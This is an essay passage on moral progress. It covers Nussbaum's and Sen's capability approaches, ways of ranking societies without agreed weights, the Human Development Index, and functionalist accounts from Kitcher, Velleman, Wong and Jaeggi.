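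A shared question may not have a single answer. Anyone can hear thunder, but people cannot observe courage in the same way, only the dangers that call for it. Nussbaum accepts that several thick definitions of a virtue may survive criticism, and thinks that ruling out the bad ones would be enough of an achievement. She also allows one answer to take different local forms. Friends in ancient Athens and modern England had different visiting customs, but in both places they enjoyed each other's company and wished each other well.

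Nussbaum takes more seriously the objection that the experiences themselves vary. Michel Foucault, the French historian of ideas, argued that the Greeks treated sexual desire much as they treated hunger and thirst, as an appetite to master, and cared little about the sex of the partner. If so, ancient and modern writers on homosexuality were not discussing quite the same thing. Nussbaum concedes that culture shapes every experience, but answers that experiences overlap enough for people to argue about them. She lists eight features of human life where the overlap is large: mortality, the body, pleasure and pain, the desire to understand, planning one's life, infancy, fellowship with others, and humour.

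Nussbaum's best evidence for universal human needs comes from the body. People of every ethnic group use calories and protein in the same way, so a child can starve in any culture, however that culture understands hunger. The evidence for a universal need for humour is weaker, and Nussbaum admits that she asserts it "somewhat boldly". *Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue* tests her framework by comparing Aristotle's account of friendship with one drawn from contemporary understandings. The comparison is productive, but a comparison on paper cannot show that people from the two periods would have come to agree.

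Another difficulty, suggested by Karl Marx, is that some questions arise only because of how a society is organised, and a better society might not face them. Aristotle objected to abolishing private property partly because nobody could then be generous with it, but similar reasoning seems to justify preserving illness so that people can nurse the sick well. Nussbaum leaves open whether virtues that depend on private property belong on her list, but she doubts that communism would make justice or courage unnecessary.

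### Nussbaum's list and Sen's refusal

A government cannot work out what to provide just from knowing that everyone faces hunger and death, so Nussbaum turned to the idea of a capability, which Sen had introduced in a 1979 lecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* defines capabilities as people's "real opportunities to do and be what they have reason to value". Sen contrasted capabilities with resources. For example, a disabled person may have the same income as a neighbour but be able to do far less with it.

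Capabilities also differ from what people actually do, which Sen calls their functionings. Gandhi, fasting in protest against British rule, was as badly nourished as a famine victim, but he could have eaten. A standard based only on nourishment would rate the two the same.

Nussbaum's list has ten entries:

| Capability | What a person should be able to do or have |
|---|---|
| Life | Live to the end of a life of normal length |
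| Bodily health | Have good health, enough food and shelter |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from assault, make choices about sex and reproduction |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Use them with the help of an education and with freedom of speech and religion |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and be angry without a life dominated by fear |
| Practical reason | Form a view of what is good and plan a life accordingly |
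| Affiliation | Live with and care for others, without humiliation or discrimination |
| Other species | Live in relation to animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy recreation |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, hold property and seek work on equal terms with others |

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*, Nussbaum derives the list from the requirements of human dignity and wants constitutions to guarantee each capability to everyone, up to a threshold. Having plenty of one capability does not make up for a shortage of another. By this standard, a society improves as more of its members reach the threshold for each capability. Sauer and colleagues prefer a measure like this, with several criteria, to any single one, because people who focus on one value, such as freedom, may miss other things that matter.

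To defend a particular entry, Nussbaum (2014) looks at lives that lack it. She uses the damage that sexual violence does to women to show why the law should protect bodily integrity, and Adam Smith's remarks on the mutilated minds of uneducated workers to help show why education matters. This method works best for the entries that concern the body most directly. Few people need persuading that assault badly damages a life, but a loyal subject of a well-run monarchy might never vote and feel no loss.

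The spheres of experience also support some entries on the list better than others. Health, affiliation, practical reason and play have obvious counterparts among the eight shared features, but the last entry, which includes a right to hold property, does not. Every society has to divide its resources, but this does not show that everyone needs such a right, and in 1987 Nussbaum had treated private property as an open question. The most recognisably liberal parts of the list need a separate argument, which her appeal to dignity is meant to supply.

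Sen (2005) declined to write a list of this kind. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, he expects some basic capabilities to appear in every list, but objects to a single list that theorists fix for every purpose and all time. He argues that people assess capabilities for different purposes, and a measure of poverty may need different entries from a charter of rights. He adds that circumstances change. In 1947, newly independent India could reasonably concentrate on elementary education and basic health, but the internet later made access to the web an important capability for Indians. Finally, public discussion can reveal capabilities that nobody had clearly recognised, as it did when feminist economists drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles.

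For similar reasons, Sen won't assign fixed weights to capabilities. Food should come first where people are dying of hunger, and shelter may matter more where most people eat well but sleep outdoors. He also rejects a strict order of priority, because even the smallest gain in a higher-ranked capability would then outweigh any gain in a lower-ranked one.

Leaving the list to public discussion makes comparisons across time difficult. If India used one list in 1947 and another in 2005, neither list alone can show whether the country improved. One solution is to describe capabilities more generally, so that the same standard applies in any era. The web did not exist in 1947, but people could already want to keep in touch with distant relatives, and an observer can ask how easily they could do so in each year.

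In a 2003 essay, Nussbaum replied to Sen that anyone who uses capabilities to judge whether a society is just must say which ones matter. Some freedoms are trivial, and others are harmful, such as a factory owner's freedom to pollute. Sen would leave the selection to public reasoning, but Jansson (2016) argues in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* that this still relies on assumptions about the good life. Sen takes deliberation to be valuable before anyone has deliberated about it. A culture that trusts elders or scripture to settle such questions would object to his procedure as well as to Nussbaum's list. Sen's position assumes less about the good life than Nussbaum's, but it is not neutral.

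### Ranking societies without agreed weights

It may seem that a list of separate goods cannot rank societies until somebody decides how much each good is worth. In fact, some rankings need no such decision. Suppose that three societies have scores out of ten for three goods:

| | Health | Liberty | Belonging |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Q | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| R | 5 | 4 | 9 |

P scores higher than Q on all three goods, so P dominates Q. Anyone who cares about these goods at all should prefer P, however they weigh one against another. If Q turned into P over a century, people who weighted the goods very differently could agree that it had improved.

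R's rank depends on the weight given to belonging. If health, liberty and belonging have positive weights *h*, *l* and *b* that add up to 1, P's weighted total minus R's is 3*h* + 3*l* − 5*b*. Since *h* + *l* = 1 − *b*, this equals 3 − 8*b*, so P beats R only if *b* is below 3/8. Q's total minus R's is *h* + *l* − 6*b*, or 1 − 7*b*, so Q beats R only if *b* is below 1/7. The split between health and liberty makes no difference because P leads R by the same margin on both, and so does Q.

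People who cannot agree on an exact weight may still agree on a range. Sen's *intersection method*, which he set out in *On Economic Inequality* (1973), ranks one option above another only when every weighting that people consider reasonable does so. The results for several ranges are:

| Reasonable weights for belonging | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Anything above 0 and below 1 | P above Q; R unranked against both |
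| 0.10 to 0.30 | P above Q and R; Q and R unranked |
| 0.20 to 0.35 | P above R, R above Q |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | P and R above Q; P and R unranked |

In the third row, people still disagree about how much belonging matters, but they have a complete ranking. It is much easier to agree on the range 0.20 to 0.35 than on a single figure.

The method requires somebody to decide which weights count as reasonable, and a person who puts 0.9 on belonging will want to know why others excluded that figure. Weights also depend on the units. If a researcher rescored belonging out of twenty, P's 4 would become 8 and R's 9 would become 18, and P would beat R only with a weight on belonging below 3/13. People therefore have to agree on the scales before they argue about weights. Dominance does not have this problem, because P is ahead of Q on every good in any units.

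But dominance requires agreement about which goods belong on the list and whether more of each is better. A religious community might believe that too much liberty leads people astray, so P's lead over Q in liberty could count against P. The scores can also be disputed, since a survey about belonging may not measure the same thing in every country. Nussbaum's threshold is a different test. If it is set at 5 for each good, P and Q fall short on belonging and R falls short on liberty, so none of them is fully just, even though P is better than Q.

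### When neither society is better

The intersection method leaves P and R unranked if reasonable weights for belonging run from 0.20 to 0.50. Further discussion might narrow that range. Sen calls such incompleteness *tentative*, as opposed to *assertive* incompleteness, which would remain even if people knew everything relevant.

Joseph Raz, the Israeli legal philosopher, thought that many gaps were of the assertive kind. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. His example was a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. A slight rise in the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was, but needn't make it better than the musical one. If the two careers had been equally good, the raise would have made the legal career better. Similarly, raising P's health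 score from 8 to 8.2 produces a society better than P, but does not settle how that society compares with R.

Raz also believed that people who would put a price on friendship do not understand what friendship is. If belonging is like that, giving it a weight alongside health is a mistake. But governments cannot always avoid the comparison. A ministry that moves a remote village closer to a hospital gives up some of the villagers' shared life for the sake of their health, and needs some view about whether the exchange is worthwhile.

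The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that such options can still be comparable, because two things can be *on a par* even when neither is better and they are not equal. She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, then imagines Talentlessi, a sculptor so bad that he is clearly less creative than Mozart, improving by tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. She argues that a tiny change in one respect cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. Yet neither seems better, and they are not equal either, since a slight improvement in one would not make him the better artist.

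John Broome, a British philosopher and economist, offers the simpler explanation that "better" is vague. There may be no sharp point at which Talentlessi catches up, just as there is no sharp point at which a balding man becomes bald. On Broome's view, it is indeterminate whether Mozart is better than Michelangelo.

If P and R are incommensurable, a change from R to P is neither an improvement nor a decline, nor a change between equals. If they are on a par, the same is true, but the two societies are also at a similar overall level, and Chang thinks that people facing such a choice can reasonably commit themselves to one option. For Broome, the claim that the change was an improvement is neither clearly true nor clearly false. The comparison between P and Q remains easy on all three views, so a relativist cannot infer from hard comparisons that no comparison is possible.

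### The Human Development Index

A published index gives each country a single number, so it cannot leave countries unranked in this way. The best-known example is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990. Sen helped design it after the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq asked him to in 1989. Sen described it as a minimal list of capabilities that existing statistics could cover, and as an improvement on judging countries by national income alone.

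UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) explain the calculation. The index covers health, education and income, and converts each indicator into a number between 0 and 1:

index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The Human Development Index (HDI) scores life expectancy on a scale from 20 to 85 years. Its education index averages the years of schooling a child can expect (scaled from 0 to 18) and the years adults have had (0 to 15). Income per person runs from $100 to $75,000, and the formula uses its logarithm because an extra dollar does less for a rich person than for a poor one. The HDI is the cube root of the product of the three indices. In 2023, Benin's indices for life expectancy, education and income were 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550, which gives an HDI of 0.515. By this formula Estonia's latest figures give 0.901, but Daily Baltic's *Estonia holds 37th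 place in UN human development ranking* (2026) reports 0.904, so UNDP may have changed a detail of the calculation since 2023.

The three indices have equal weight, but the formula values a year of life differently in different countries. In Benin, one more year of life expectancy raises the HDI as much as about $355 more income per person does. In a country with a life expectancy of 81 and an income of $60,000 per person, the equivalent is about $6,600. The economist Martin Ravallion criticised these hidden trade-offs in 2012, since few people who saw them written down would defend them. Sen himself thinks people should discuss valuations openly rather than leave them to a mechanical formula.

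A single score can also conceal large differences. In UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025), Brunei and Kazakhstan both score 0.837. Brunei's income per person was $75,827 and Kazakhstan's $30,989, but adults in Kazakhstan averaged 12.5 years of schooling, against 9.3 in Brunei. Giving education a little more weight would put Kazakhstan ahead, and giving income a little more would put Brunei ahead, so the intersection method would leave the pair unranked.

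According to Our World in Data's *Human Development Index*, the HDI doesn't capture inequality, sustainability or how people feel about their lives. UNDP publishes a separate index that adjusts for inequality by comparing the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which falls further below the ordinary average as a distribution becomes more unequal. If two people earn 1 and 9, the ordinary average is 5 and the geometric mean is 3, which is 40 per cent lower, so UNDP would cut the income index by 40 per cent. Adjusting all three dimensions this way lowered Nepal's 2023 score from 0.622 to 0.437. Even this index cannot show whether the same people are poor, ill and unschooled, because the data for each dimension come from different sources.

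Equality between men and women raises a further problem. Sen observes that women who receive the same care as men tend to live longer. If justice required only an equal capability for long life, doctors should give men more care, which would be unfair to women. He concludes that capabilities cannot replace fair procedures. In his other example, Natasha has decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her to. She does what she would have chosen anyway, but the order still violates her freedom. When the UNDP compares men's and women's development, it accounts for the difference in lifespan by setting its life expectancy targets for women five years higher.

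The HDI also omits liberty, so a dictatorship with good clinics and schools can score well, and a country could free its political prisoners without changing its score. Governments that disagree about liberty accept the index partly because of this omission. UNDP published a Human Freedom Index in 1991, but many governments objected, and UNDP soon abandoned it.

Nature is a more recent addition to measures of human development. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex PHDI Table* (2025) adjusts the HDI for carbon emissions and material use. This lowers Iceland's score from 0.972 to 0.735 and its rank by 40 places, and Norway's score from 0.970 to 0.723 and its rank by 49. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) introduces a Nature Relationship Index covering 152 countries and territories. Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026) describes the index as a measure of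 whether nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded. Countries with low human development average 0.62 on it and those with very high human development average 0.61, while countries in the middle score lowest.

The gap of 0.01 is tiny, but it is enough to change the ranking. As a group, the countries with very high human development are ahead of the group with low human development in health, schooling and income, so they dominate it on those three goods. They no longer do once nature is added to the list. Adding a good can break a dominance ranking, but it cannot create one unless the two societies were previously level on everything. A longer list therefore leaves out less of what people value, but it ranks fewer pairs of societies without weights.

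### Whether the list belongs to one culture

Critics often call Nussbaum's list liberal because it includes freedom of speech, equal political rights and choice in reproduction. Sen rejects the assumption that such values are uniquely Western. Akbar, the Mughal emperor of India, was legislating for religious freedom around the time the Inquisition burned Giordano Bruno in Rome in 1600. Nelson Mandela wrote that he first saw democracy as a boy, at meetings in the regent's house in Mqhekezweni, where both chiefs and labourers could speak. He also recorded that women at those meetings were second-class citizens, so the example supports some of the list's political entries better than it supports equal standing for everyone. Such examples show that people outside the West have valued liberty, but not how much weight it should have against other goods.

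One defence against the charge of liberalism is to keep the entries vague and let each society fill them in, as Nussbaum does with friendship. But a vague entry may rule out very little. A Spartan citizen could have claimed that communal meals gave him as much affiliation as anyone could want. To criticise Sparta, Nussbaum needs the part of the affiliation entry that excludes humiliation and discrimination, which a Spartan would dispute. Health and bodily integrity are less open to this problem, since no local version of "good health" includes a broken bone. The list is therefore most specific and least open to challenge where cultures already agree.

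Paternalism is a separate worry, because people may not want some of the goods a theorist says they need. Nussbaum and Sen answer that a capability is an opportunity, which people may decline. Sen argues, for example, that immigrants' freedom to keep their ancestral customs is important but gives nobody a reason to make them do so. Likewise, a monk may fast and a hermit may live alone, provided they could have done otherwise.

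This reply works well for adults whose choices affect only themselves, but it is weaker when the opportunity itself changes a community. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin, members of a Christian group that lives apart from modern society, to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The parents feared that high school would draw the children away from the faith. No policy could fully protect both the children's opportunities and the Amish way of life. More schooling would have given the children more real opportunities, including the opportunity to leave, but it might have made that way of life harder to sustain for those who wanted to stay.

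The philosopher Thaddeus Metz, who works in South Africa, has developed an ethics in which such losses are central. *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007) draws on moral beliefs, expressed in sayings such as "a person is a person through other persons", that he finds more common in sub-Saharan Africa than in the West. They include the beliefs that a group should seek consensus rather than simply outvote dissenters, that punishment should aim at reconciliation more than retribution, and that people have some duty to marry and have children. Metz explains these beliefs by a single basic value, a kind of community in which people both share a way of life, thinking of themselves as "we", and act out of care for one another's well-being. By this standard, a society improves as these relationships become stronger and include more people.

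Nussbaum's list also includes companionship, as affiliation, and she gives it a special role in shaping the other capabilities. *Recovering Nussbaum's Aristotelian roots* builds on that role to argue that climate change calls for a more relational version of her approach. But Nussbaum asks whether each individual has the opportunity for companionship, whereas Metz values the relationship itself. The difference matters because belonging is hard to provide as an opportunity alone. If everyone in a village is free to take part in communal life but nobody does, there is no communal life to join. Nussbaum can reply that a duty to marry is a heavy burden on people who would be miserable in marriage, especially where wives have little power.

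A society can be close-knit and still fail Metz's standard. Masters and slaves may live side by side and follow the same customs, but slavery is wrong on his account because the masters don't act for the slaves' good and the slaves have not joined them willingly. On Nussbaum's account, it is wrong because slaves lack nearly everything on her list. Metz does not speak for all African philosophers. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye, for example, defended a moderate communitarianism that leaves individuals free to question their community's values.

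Nimi Hoffmann and Metz argued in 2017 that the capability approach and the African ethic of *ubuntu*, or humanity towards others, are closer than they look, because people can have most capabilities only through relationships. That makes it reasonable to combine the two views, though not to treat them as the same. In the earlier example, a follower of Metz might give belonging a weight of 0.6 and a follower of Nussbaum 0.2. If every weight from 0.2 to 0.6 is reasonable, P and R rank above Q, but nobody can say that a change between P and R in either direction would be an improvement.

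## Improvement as morality doing its job better

Functionalists define moral improvement by how well moral norms do their job, which philosophers call the function of morality. People who weigh belonging and liberty differently may still agree on what that function is, just as a cook and a carpenter who want different knives can agree on which of two bread knives cuts bread better. If moral norms have the same function in every society, people could compare value systems by how well they serve it, without agreeing on how to weigh different goods or on whether there are any moral truths.

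In *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life*, Sodoma gives the criterion that a change is progressive if it allows a system of moral norms to fulfil its function better, and regressive if it makes the system worse at its function or obstructs later improvement. People can apply this test without a picture of the perfect society, but they need to know what the function is, and functionalists disagree about that. Philip Kitcher thinks it is to make up for the limits of people's concern for one another. J. David Velleman thinks it is to make people intelligible to one another. David Wong thinks it is to coordinate people with each other and to bring order to each person's conflicting impulses. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry proposes that it is cooperation.

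### Kitcher's social technology

Kitcher's account begins with what he calls psychological altruism. Suppose an ape finds some fruit. Alone, it would want to eat all of it, but it notices a hungry companion and comes to want to share. If it does so because it perceives the companion's hunger, and not in the hope of a later favour, it is a psychological altruist. Kitcher argues in *The Ethical Project* (2011), which he summarises in *Précis of The Ethical Project* (2012), that early humans, like chimpanzees and bonobos, were altruistic enough to live in groups but not enough to do so smoothly. A tempting reward or a rival coalition could lead one member to ignore what another plainly wanted, which Kitcher calls an *altruism failure*. Among apes, such failures lead to fights and then to long bouts of grooming to restore peace, which limits group size.

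The human remedy was *normative guidance*, the ability to give oneself commands such as "Don't do that!" At first, people probably obeyed because they feared how others would react. Groups later drew on other feelings, including pride, solidarity, and awe of unseen ancestors and gods. Kitcher thinks the earliest rules required people to share and forbade them to start violence, and that small bands worked these rules out together at least 50,000 years ago.

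Kitcher then suggests how such simple rules could have grown into the moral codes of the ancient world. A rule to share food gives people a reason to produce more of it, so they divide up the work. A band that does this can gain from trade with neighboring bands, but only if its members stop attacking them, so some rules come to protect outsiders. Skilled work also makes qualities such as industry and courage valuable. He offers this as a possible history, not the actual one, to show that people could have developed morality without divine revelation and without discovering moral facts.

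Kitcher compares morality with transport technology. People built vehicles to reach distant places more quickly, then solved the problems vehicles created with better roads, traffic signals, driving lessons and insurance. Engineers make progress whenever they solve such a problem, though there is no ideal transport system for them to reach. Kitcher calls this "progress from" as opposed to "progress to".

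Morality acquired new functions in the same way. Rules that secured food and safety allowed people to develop their talents and want more from life, so expanding human possibilities became a second function. This function conflicts with the first, much as speed conflicts with safety in transport planning, because a society that cultivates exceptional talent tends to become unequal.

Kitcher would have people weigh a change's gains and losses against the problems that produced morality's functions. He rejects the rule that progress must leave no function worse off, which resembles dominance, and the rule that any gain in one function counts, whatever the losses in others. As Sodoma reports, he accepts that some changes will be better or worse overall, some will divide into a progressive part and a regressive part, and some will be too mixed to judge. His standard therefore yields only a partial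 ordering of changes.

Kitcher takes one example from early laws of retaliation. If a man of high rank killed the child of another, the law required the killer's own child to be put to death. Later laws punished the killer instead. Kitcher thinks this looks very much like an improvement, though not a final answer about punishment. It is an improvement by the functional standard because the newer law still discouraged killing but no longer ignored the wishes of an innocent child.

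### Woolman's conversation

Kitcher's main historical case is John Woolman, a Quaker who lived in colonial New Jersey. Woolman's employer asked him to write a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. He did it, felt "afflicted in his mind", and later devoted most of his adult life to opposing slavery. Kitcher argues that if moral progress were a matter of discovery, Woolman should have detected something that others missed, as Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays by noticing a glowing screen. But thousands of people performed similar tasks without any such reaction. Woolman's journal is full of arguments about Christian duty, because he spent years discussing slavery with other Quakers and with its defenders. It contains no graphic account of the treatment of slaves and does not portray any enslaved person as an individual.

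Kitcher concludes that the progress came through conversation. He also explains moral truth in terms of progress, reversing the usual order. On his account, "Slavery is wrong" is true if progressive changes introduced the rule against slavery and people would keep that rule through every further progressive change.

A realist can accept most of this story. Nagel, for example, could reply that the reasons against slavery were available to all of Woolman's neighbours and that his unease was the first sign that he had noticed them. Kitcher answers that people have many conflicting feelings and can't tell by introspection which are the moral ones, so Woolman needed other people's views before he could trust his own. This explains well how Woolman became confident, but it doesn't settle whether he was confident about a fact that existed before the conversation began.

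Kitcher proposes an *ideal conversation* for present disputes, which would include all human beings, even those not yet born. Since nobody can hold it, smaller groups of people with different backgrounds should try to approximate it. The participants know the relevant facts, including how each proposal would affect others. They set aside desires that conflict with rules they all accept, and each gives some weight to what the others want. If their desires still conflict, they consider how everyone else would judge the competing claims. Groups that cannot agree may try different ways of living, within limits, and see how these work. Kitcher expects such a conversation to support equal opportunity for a worthwhile life, but he calls this a proposal because he thinks there are no experts in ethics.

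One of Kitcher's conditions weakens the claim that his account is culture-free. He regards a conversation as defective if its participants believe that a divine being prescribes how people should act. He may be right that no such being exists, but most people who have ever lived would fail this test, including Woolman, who argued from scripture.

### Velleman's relativist standard

In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, Velleman (2015) arrives at a functional standard from a different starting point, since he denies that any morality is valid for everyone. He argues that communities often cannot even disagree about morality, partly because they recognise different kinds of action. Russian, for instance, has one word for an outright lie and another, *vranyo*, for an untruth that the speaker does not expect anyone to believe and that listeners politely pretend to accept. English speakers do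 not recognise *vranyo* as a distinct kind of action, so they cannot permit or forbid it as such. Kauppinen (2015), in a review of the book, doubts that this matters much, because Russians can still deceive people to gain an advantage, and foreigners can disagree with them about whether that is wrong.

The rest of Velleman's argument concerns reasons:

1. People have a deep drive to deal with others as persons, and they can do this only if they understand one another.
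2. They have to interpret each other quickly, so they assume that others believe and want roughly what they themselves do.
3. To be understood, each person must more or less fit that assumption. Members of a community therefore converge on ordinary ways of thinking, feeling and acting.
4. These shared ways determine what counts as a reason for the members. Communities converge on different ways, so the same facts can give their members different reasons.
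5. The need to understand and be understood is the same in every community, and a way of life can meet it well or badly. One way of life can therefore be better than another by a standard that belongs to neither.

Velleman explains the fourth step by comparing reasons with weight. Rocks fall down on both Earth and Mars, but "down" is a different direction on each because each planet exerts its own pull. Velleman thinks a community's customs exert a similar pull on its members. He adds that reasons guide people only from within a point of view. A walker on Fifth Avenue who hears that Washington Square is straight ahead knows where to go. Hearing that it is straight ahead of David Velleman at noon on 1 January 2020 would help the walker only if he knew that he was Velleman and that it was noon on that day. Likewise, an ethnographer who writes that the Kikuyu of Kenya permit female circumcision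 reports a fact, while a Kikuyu who calls the practice permissible guides other Kikuyu.

The fifth step makes progress possible, but with an odd restriction. According to Kauppinen, Velleman lets people rank ways of life by how well they support mutual understanding, yet holds that a better way of life gives no reasons to people who live by a worse one. They would have to improve their way of life for reasons of their own. This protects them from foreigners who want to impose a superior code, but it also means that judging one way of life better than another has little bearing on how anyone should act.

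Kauppinen also objects that being ordinary does not justify anything. The ordinary way of arresting black people may be brutal, and then the problem is that it is ordinary. Velleman can reply that human nature limits what people will find intelligible, since everyone dislikes pain, and that social life generally favours helpful attitudes over hostile ones. But police brutality is intelligible both to the officers and to the people they beat.

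The third step is also open to doubt, because people can often understand those who live very differently. Benedict's readers needed only a page or so of explanation to follow the reasoning of the Kwakiutl raiders. Mutual understanding may therefore require much less conformity than Velleman supposes, in which case the need for it gives people weaker reasons to follow local custom.

### Sodoma's amendments

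Sodoma, whose dissertation also criticises relativists who imagine harmonious communities, defends a version of Velleman's standard that drops any reference to an ideal end state. Sodoma treats the closing of "hermeneutical gaps" as a model of moral progress. The philosopher Miranda Fricker had used such phrases for cases where a society lacks the concepts that some of its members need to make sense of their own experience. In Fricker's best-known example, from the 1970s, Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University in Ithaca because a professor kept touching her. When she applied for unemployment benefits she could not name the reason, and the state turned her down. In 1975 a group of women in Ithaca settled on the term "sexual harassment", and many other women recognised what had happened to them.

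This amendment makes Velleman's standard much more critical of existing customs. A society may look intelligible to its dominant members while leaving others unable to explain their own lives, and by the amended standard it improves when those others can explain them. But new concepts can make people seem intelligible when they are not. In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a doctor in New Orleans, claimed that slaves who ran away had a mental disease, which he named drapetomania. The term let slaveholders explain escapes without admitting that slaves wanted to be free. To exclude such cases, a defender of the standard has to require that the understanding be accurate and mutual, so that slaves could recognise themselves in the slaveholder's description.

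Sodoma thinks the main advantage of functional standards is that they do not require societies to become alike. Many accounts of progress do, including Immanuel Kant's. Kant expected Europe to eventually give laws to the other continents, and such ideas later helped people present colonial rule as help for societies they considered backward. On a functional account, two moral systems may do the same job equally well and remain permanently different. Sodoma does not think this refutes the rival accounts, whose defenders may have other grounds for opposing conquest.

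Judging improvement by how well a morality functions is also less of a safeguard against justifying conquest than it seems. British officials in India defended their rule partly by claiming that it kept the peace, which is a claim about how well a system of order functions. Such conquests are wrong because having better norms at home gives nobody the right to rule other people, whichever standard of improvement the conqueror uses.

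### Wong's several adequate moralities

Wong, an American philosopher, calls his view "pluralistic relativism" and accepts the name relativist, but he denies that every moral code is adequate. As Sodoma explains it, morality has two functions, to promote beneficial cooperation between people and to help each individual reconcile conflicting inclinations. These functions rule out many possible codes. A group that praised its members for breaking promises to one another would soon be unable to cooperate. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), Wong argues that any adequate morality must include some norm of reciprocity, because few people will keep helping others who never help them.

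Several moralities can meet these requirements. One may give priority to community and the duties of relationships, and another to individual rights. Wong's evidence for this is what he calls moral ambivalence, the experience of coming to appreciate the other side of a moral conflict. Someone who reads both Metz and Nussbaum may well feel it. If both moralities are adequate, a change from one to the other is neither an improvement nor a decline. Wong's view is therefore more useful for rejecting inadequate moralities than for ranking adequate ones, though he writes elsewhere that moralities can perform their functions "more or less well".

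His two functions can also conflict. A strict code may coordinate a group very well while making life miserable for members whose temperament does not suit it. Benedict describes a kindly, helpful man on Dobu whose neighbours thought him crazy.

### Jaeggi on learning from crises

Rahel Jaeggi, a philosopher in Berlin, works in critical theory, which studies society in order to free people from domination. Like Kitcher, she thinks of progress as movement away from problems. Pinkard (2025), in *Forms of Life*, examines how she combines this idea with Hegel's account of learning through experience. In *Précis*, a summary of her book *Progress and Regression*, Jaeggi (2025) judges change by how it comes about, not by its result. If she woke up able to fly, she would not have made progress in flying, because she would have learned nothing.

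Jaeggi applies this to *forms of life*, meaning connected sets of practices and institutions such as the family or a whole economy. Forms of life exist to solve problems, and they may solve the same problem in different ways. When clean drinking water was scarce, people in medieval Europe brewed beer, and people in Korea made soup.

Progress, however, concerns what Jaeggi calls *second-order problems*. If the rains fail and a farming society runs out of food, it has a first-order problem. If droughts come regularly and the society still builds no grain stores, it has a second-order problem, because something in its beliefs or institutions is preventing it from responding. Jaeggi's modern example is a governor of Utah who asked people to pray about the drying of the Colorado River. A society progresses when it overcomes such obstacles and becomes better at learning, and regresses when it blocks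 learning or loses abilities it had.

Jaeggi presented an earlier version of these tests in *Critique of Forms of Life*. According to Ebner-Landy's *Norm Smuggling*, she judged a form of life there partly by its ability to "deal rationally with crises". Her newer book puts more weight on avoiding regression. La Vie des idées (2026) connects this with the German philosopher Theodor Adorno, who described progress as resistance to the constant danger of falling back.

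Jaeggi thinks progress can take many paths and that the same criteria apply to all of them. One can call Europe's turn to fascism a regression without comparing Europe with anywhere else. Her standard is therefore better suited to comparing periods of one society than to comparing separate societies.

This view has trouble with societies that learn the wrong lesson. After Nat Turner led a slave revolt in Virginia in 1831, the state's legislature openly debated whether to end slavery gradually, something few slave societies had ever done. It decided against ending slavery and imposed tighter controls on black preachers and religious meetings. Virginia had reflected on a crisis and become better at preventing revolts. Jaeggi can answer that restoring a failing system to working order is not enough, and that Virginia blocked its own learning by excluding the slaves, who knew most about slavery.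 This is a good answer, but it works only if the slaves' experience counts, which the legislators denied.

Some welcome changes also involve no learning. In 1873 the Sultan of Zanzibar closed his slave market because Britain threatened to blockade the island. People whom traders would have sold there were better off, even if the sultan had learned nothing. Jaeggi would call this a change for the better but not progress, as would people who hold the narrow conception of moral progress.

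### Who decides what morality is for

Functionalists mostly look for the function of morality in its origins, but the evidence about those origins is thin. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, argue that the history of morality began well before the altruism failures that Kitcher describes. They also doubt that moral progress is likely to continue over the long term, as his definition of moral truth requires.

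Even an accurate history would not settle the matter, since things can acquire better uses than their original ones. Feathers probably evolved before flight, perhaps for warmth or display, but we judge an eagle's wing by how well it flies. Kitcher allows for this by recognising derived functions, but then someone must weigh the functions against each other. O'Connor, Fulton and colleagues, in *Deus Ex Machina*, agree with him that progress is better understood as improving an existing state than as approaching a fixed end, but argue that conflicts between functions force him to rely on a moral position of his own.

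*The Evolution of Moral Progress*, by Buchanan and Powell, raises a version of Moore's open question by pointing out that one can always ask whether coping with altruism failures is all that people should ultimately care about. Kitcher asks people who reject morality altogether what alternative they have, apart from returning to the tense life of apes. Avoiding that life is a strong reason to have some morality, but it doesn't help in choosing between two moralities that both keep the peace.

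Wong offers a better defence. According to Sodoma, he uses what Rawls called reflective equilibrium, adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they agree, rather than trying to derive what people ought to do from a fact about what morality does. The claim that morality exists to promote cooperation is then justified by how well it makes sense of moral beliefs found in many cultures. But if people accept this function because it fits their moral beliefs, they cannot use it as an independent check on those beliefs. It can still expose inconsistencies, and it assumes less than a full list of goods does, since every society needs its members to cooperate.

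### A stable caste society

In a hypothetical society, people inherit their rank and occupation, everyone knows what to expect of everyone else, violence is rare, and the lowest castes accept their position as just. This society does very well by Velleman's original standard, because few societies make their members' conduct so easy to interpret. It also does well by a simple standard of cooperation. Jaeggi's standard concerns how societies learn from crises, and this one has had no crisis to learn from.

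In *Natural Moralities*, Wong argues that a morality should be justifiable to the people who live under it without relying on falsehoods. A caste society fails this test if its lowest castes accept their position only because they believe they are naturally impure. The condition is attractive, but one may ask how it follows from the function of morality, since a society could cooperate smoothly on the basis of a shared falsehood.

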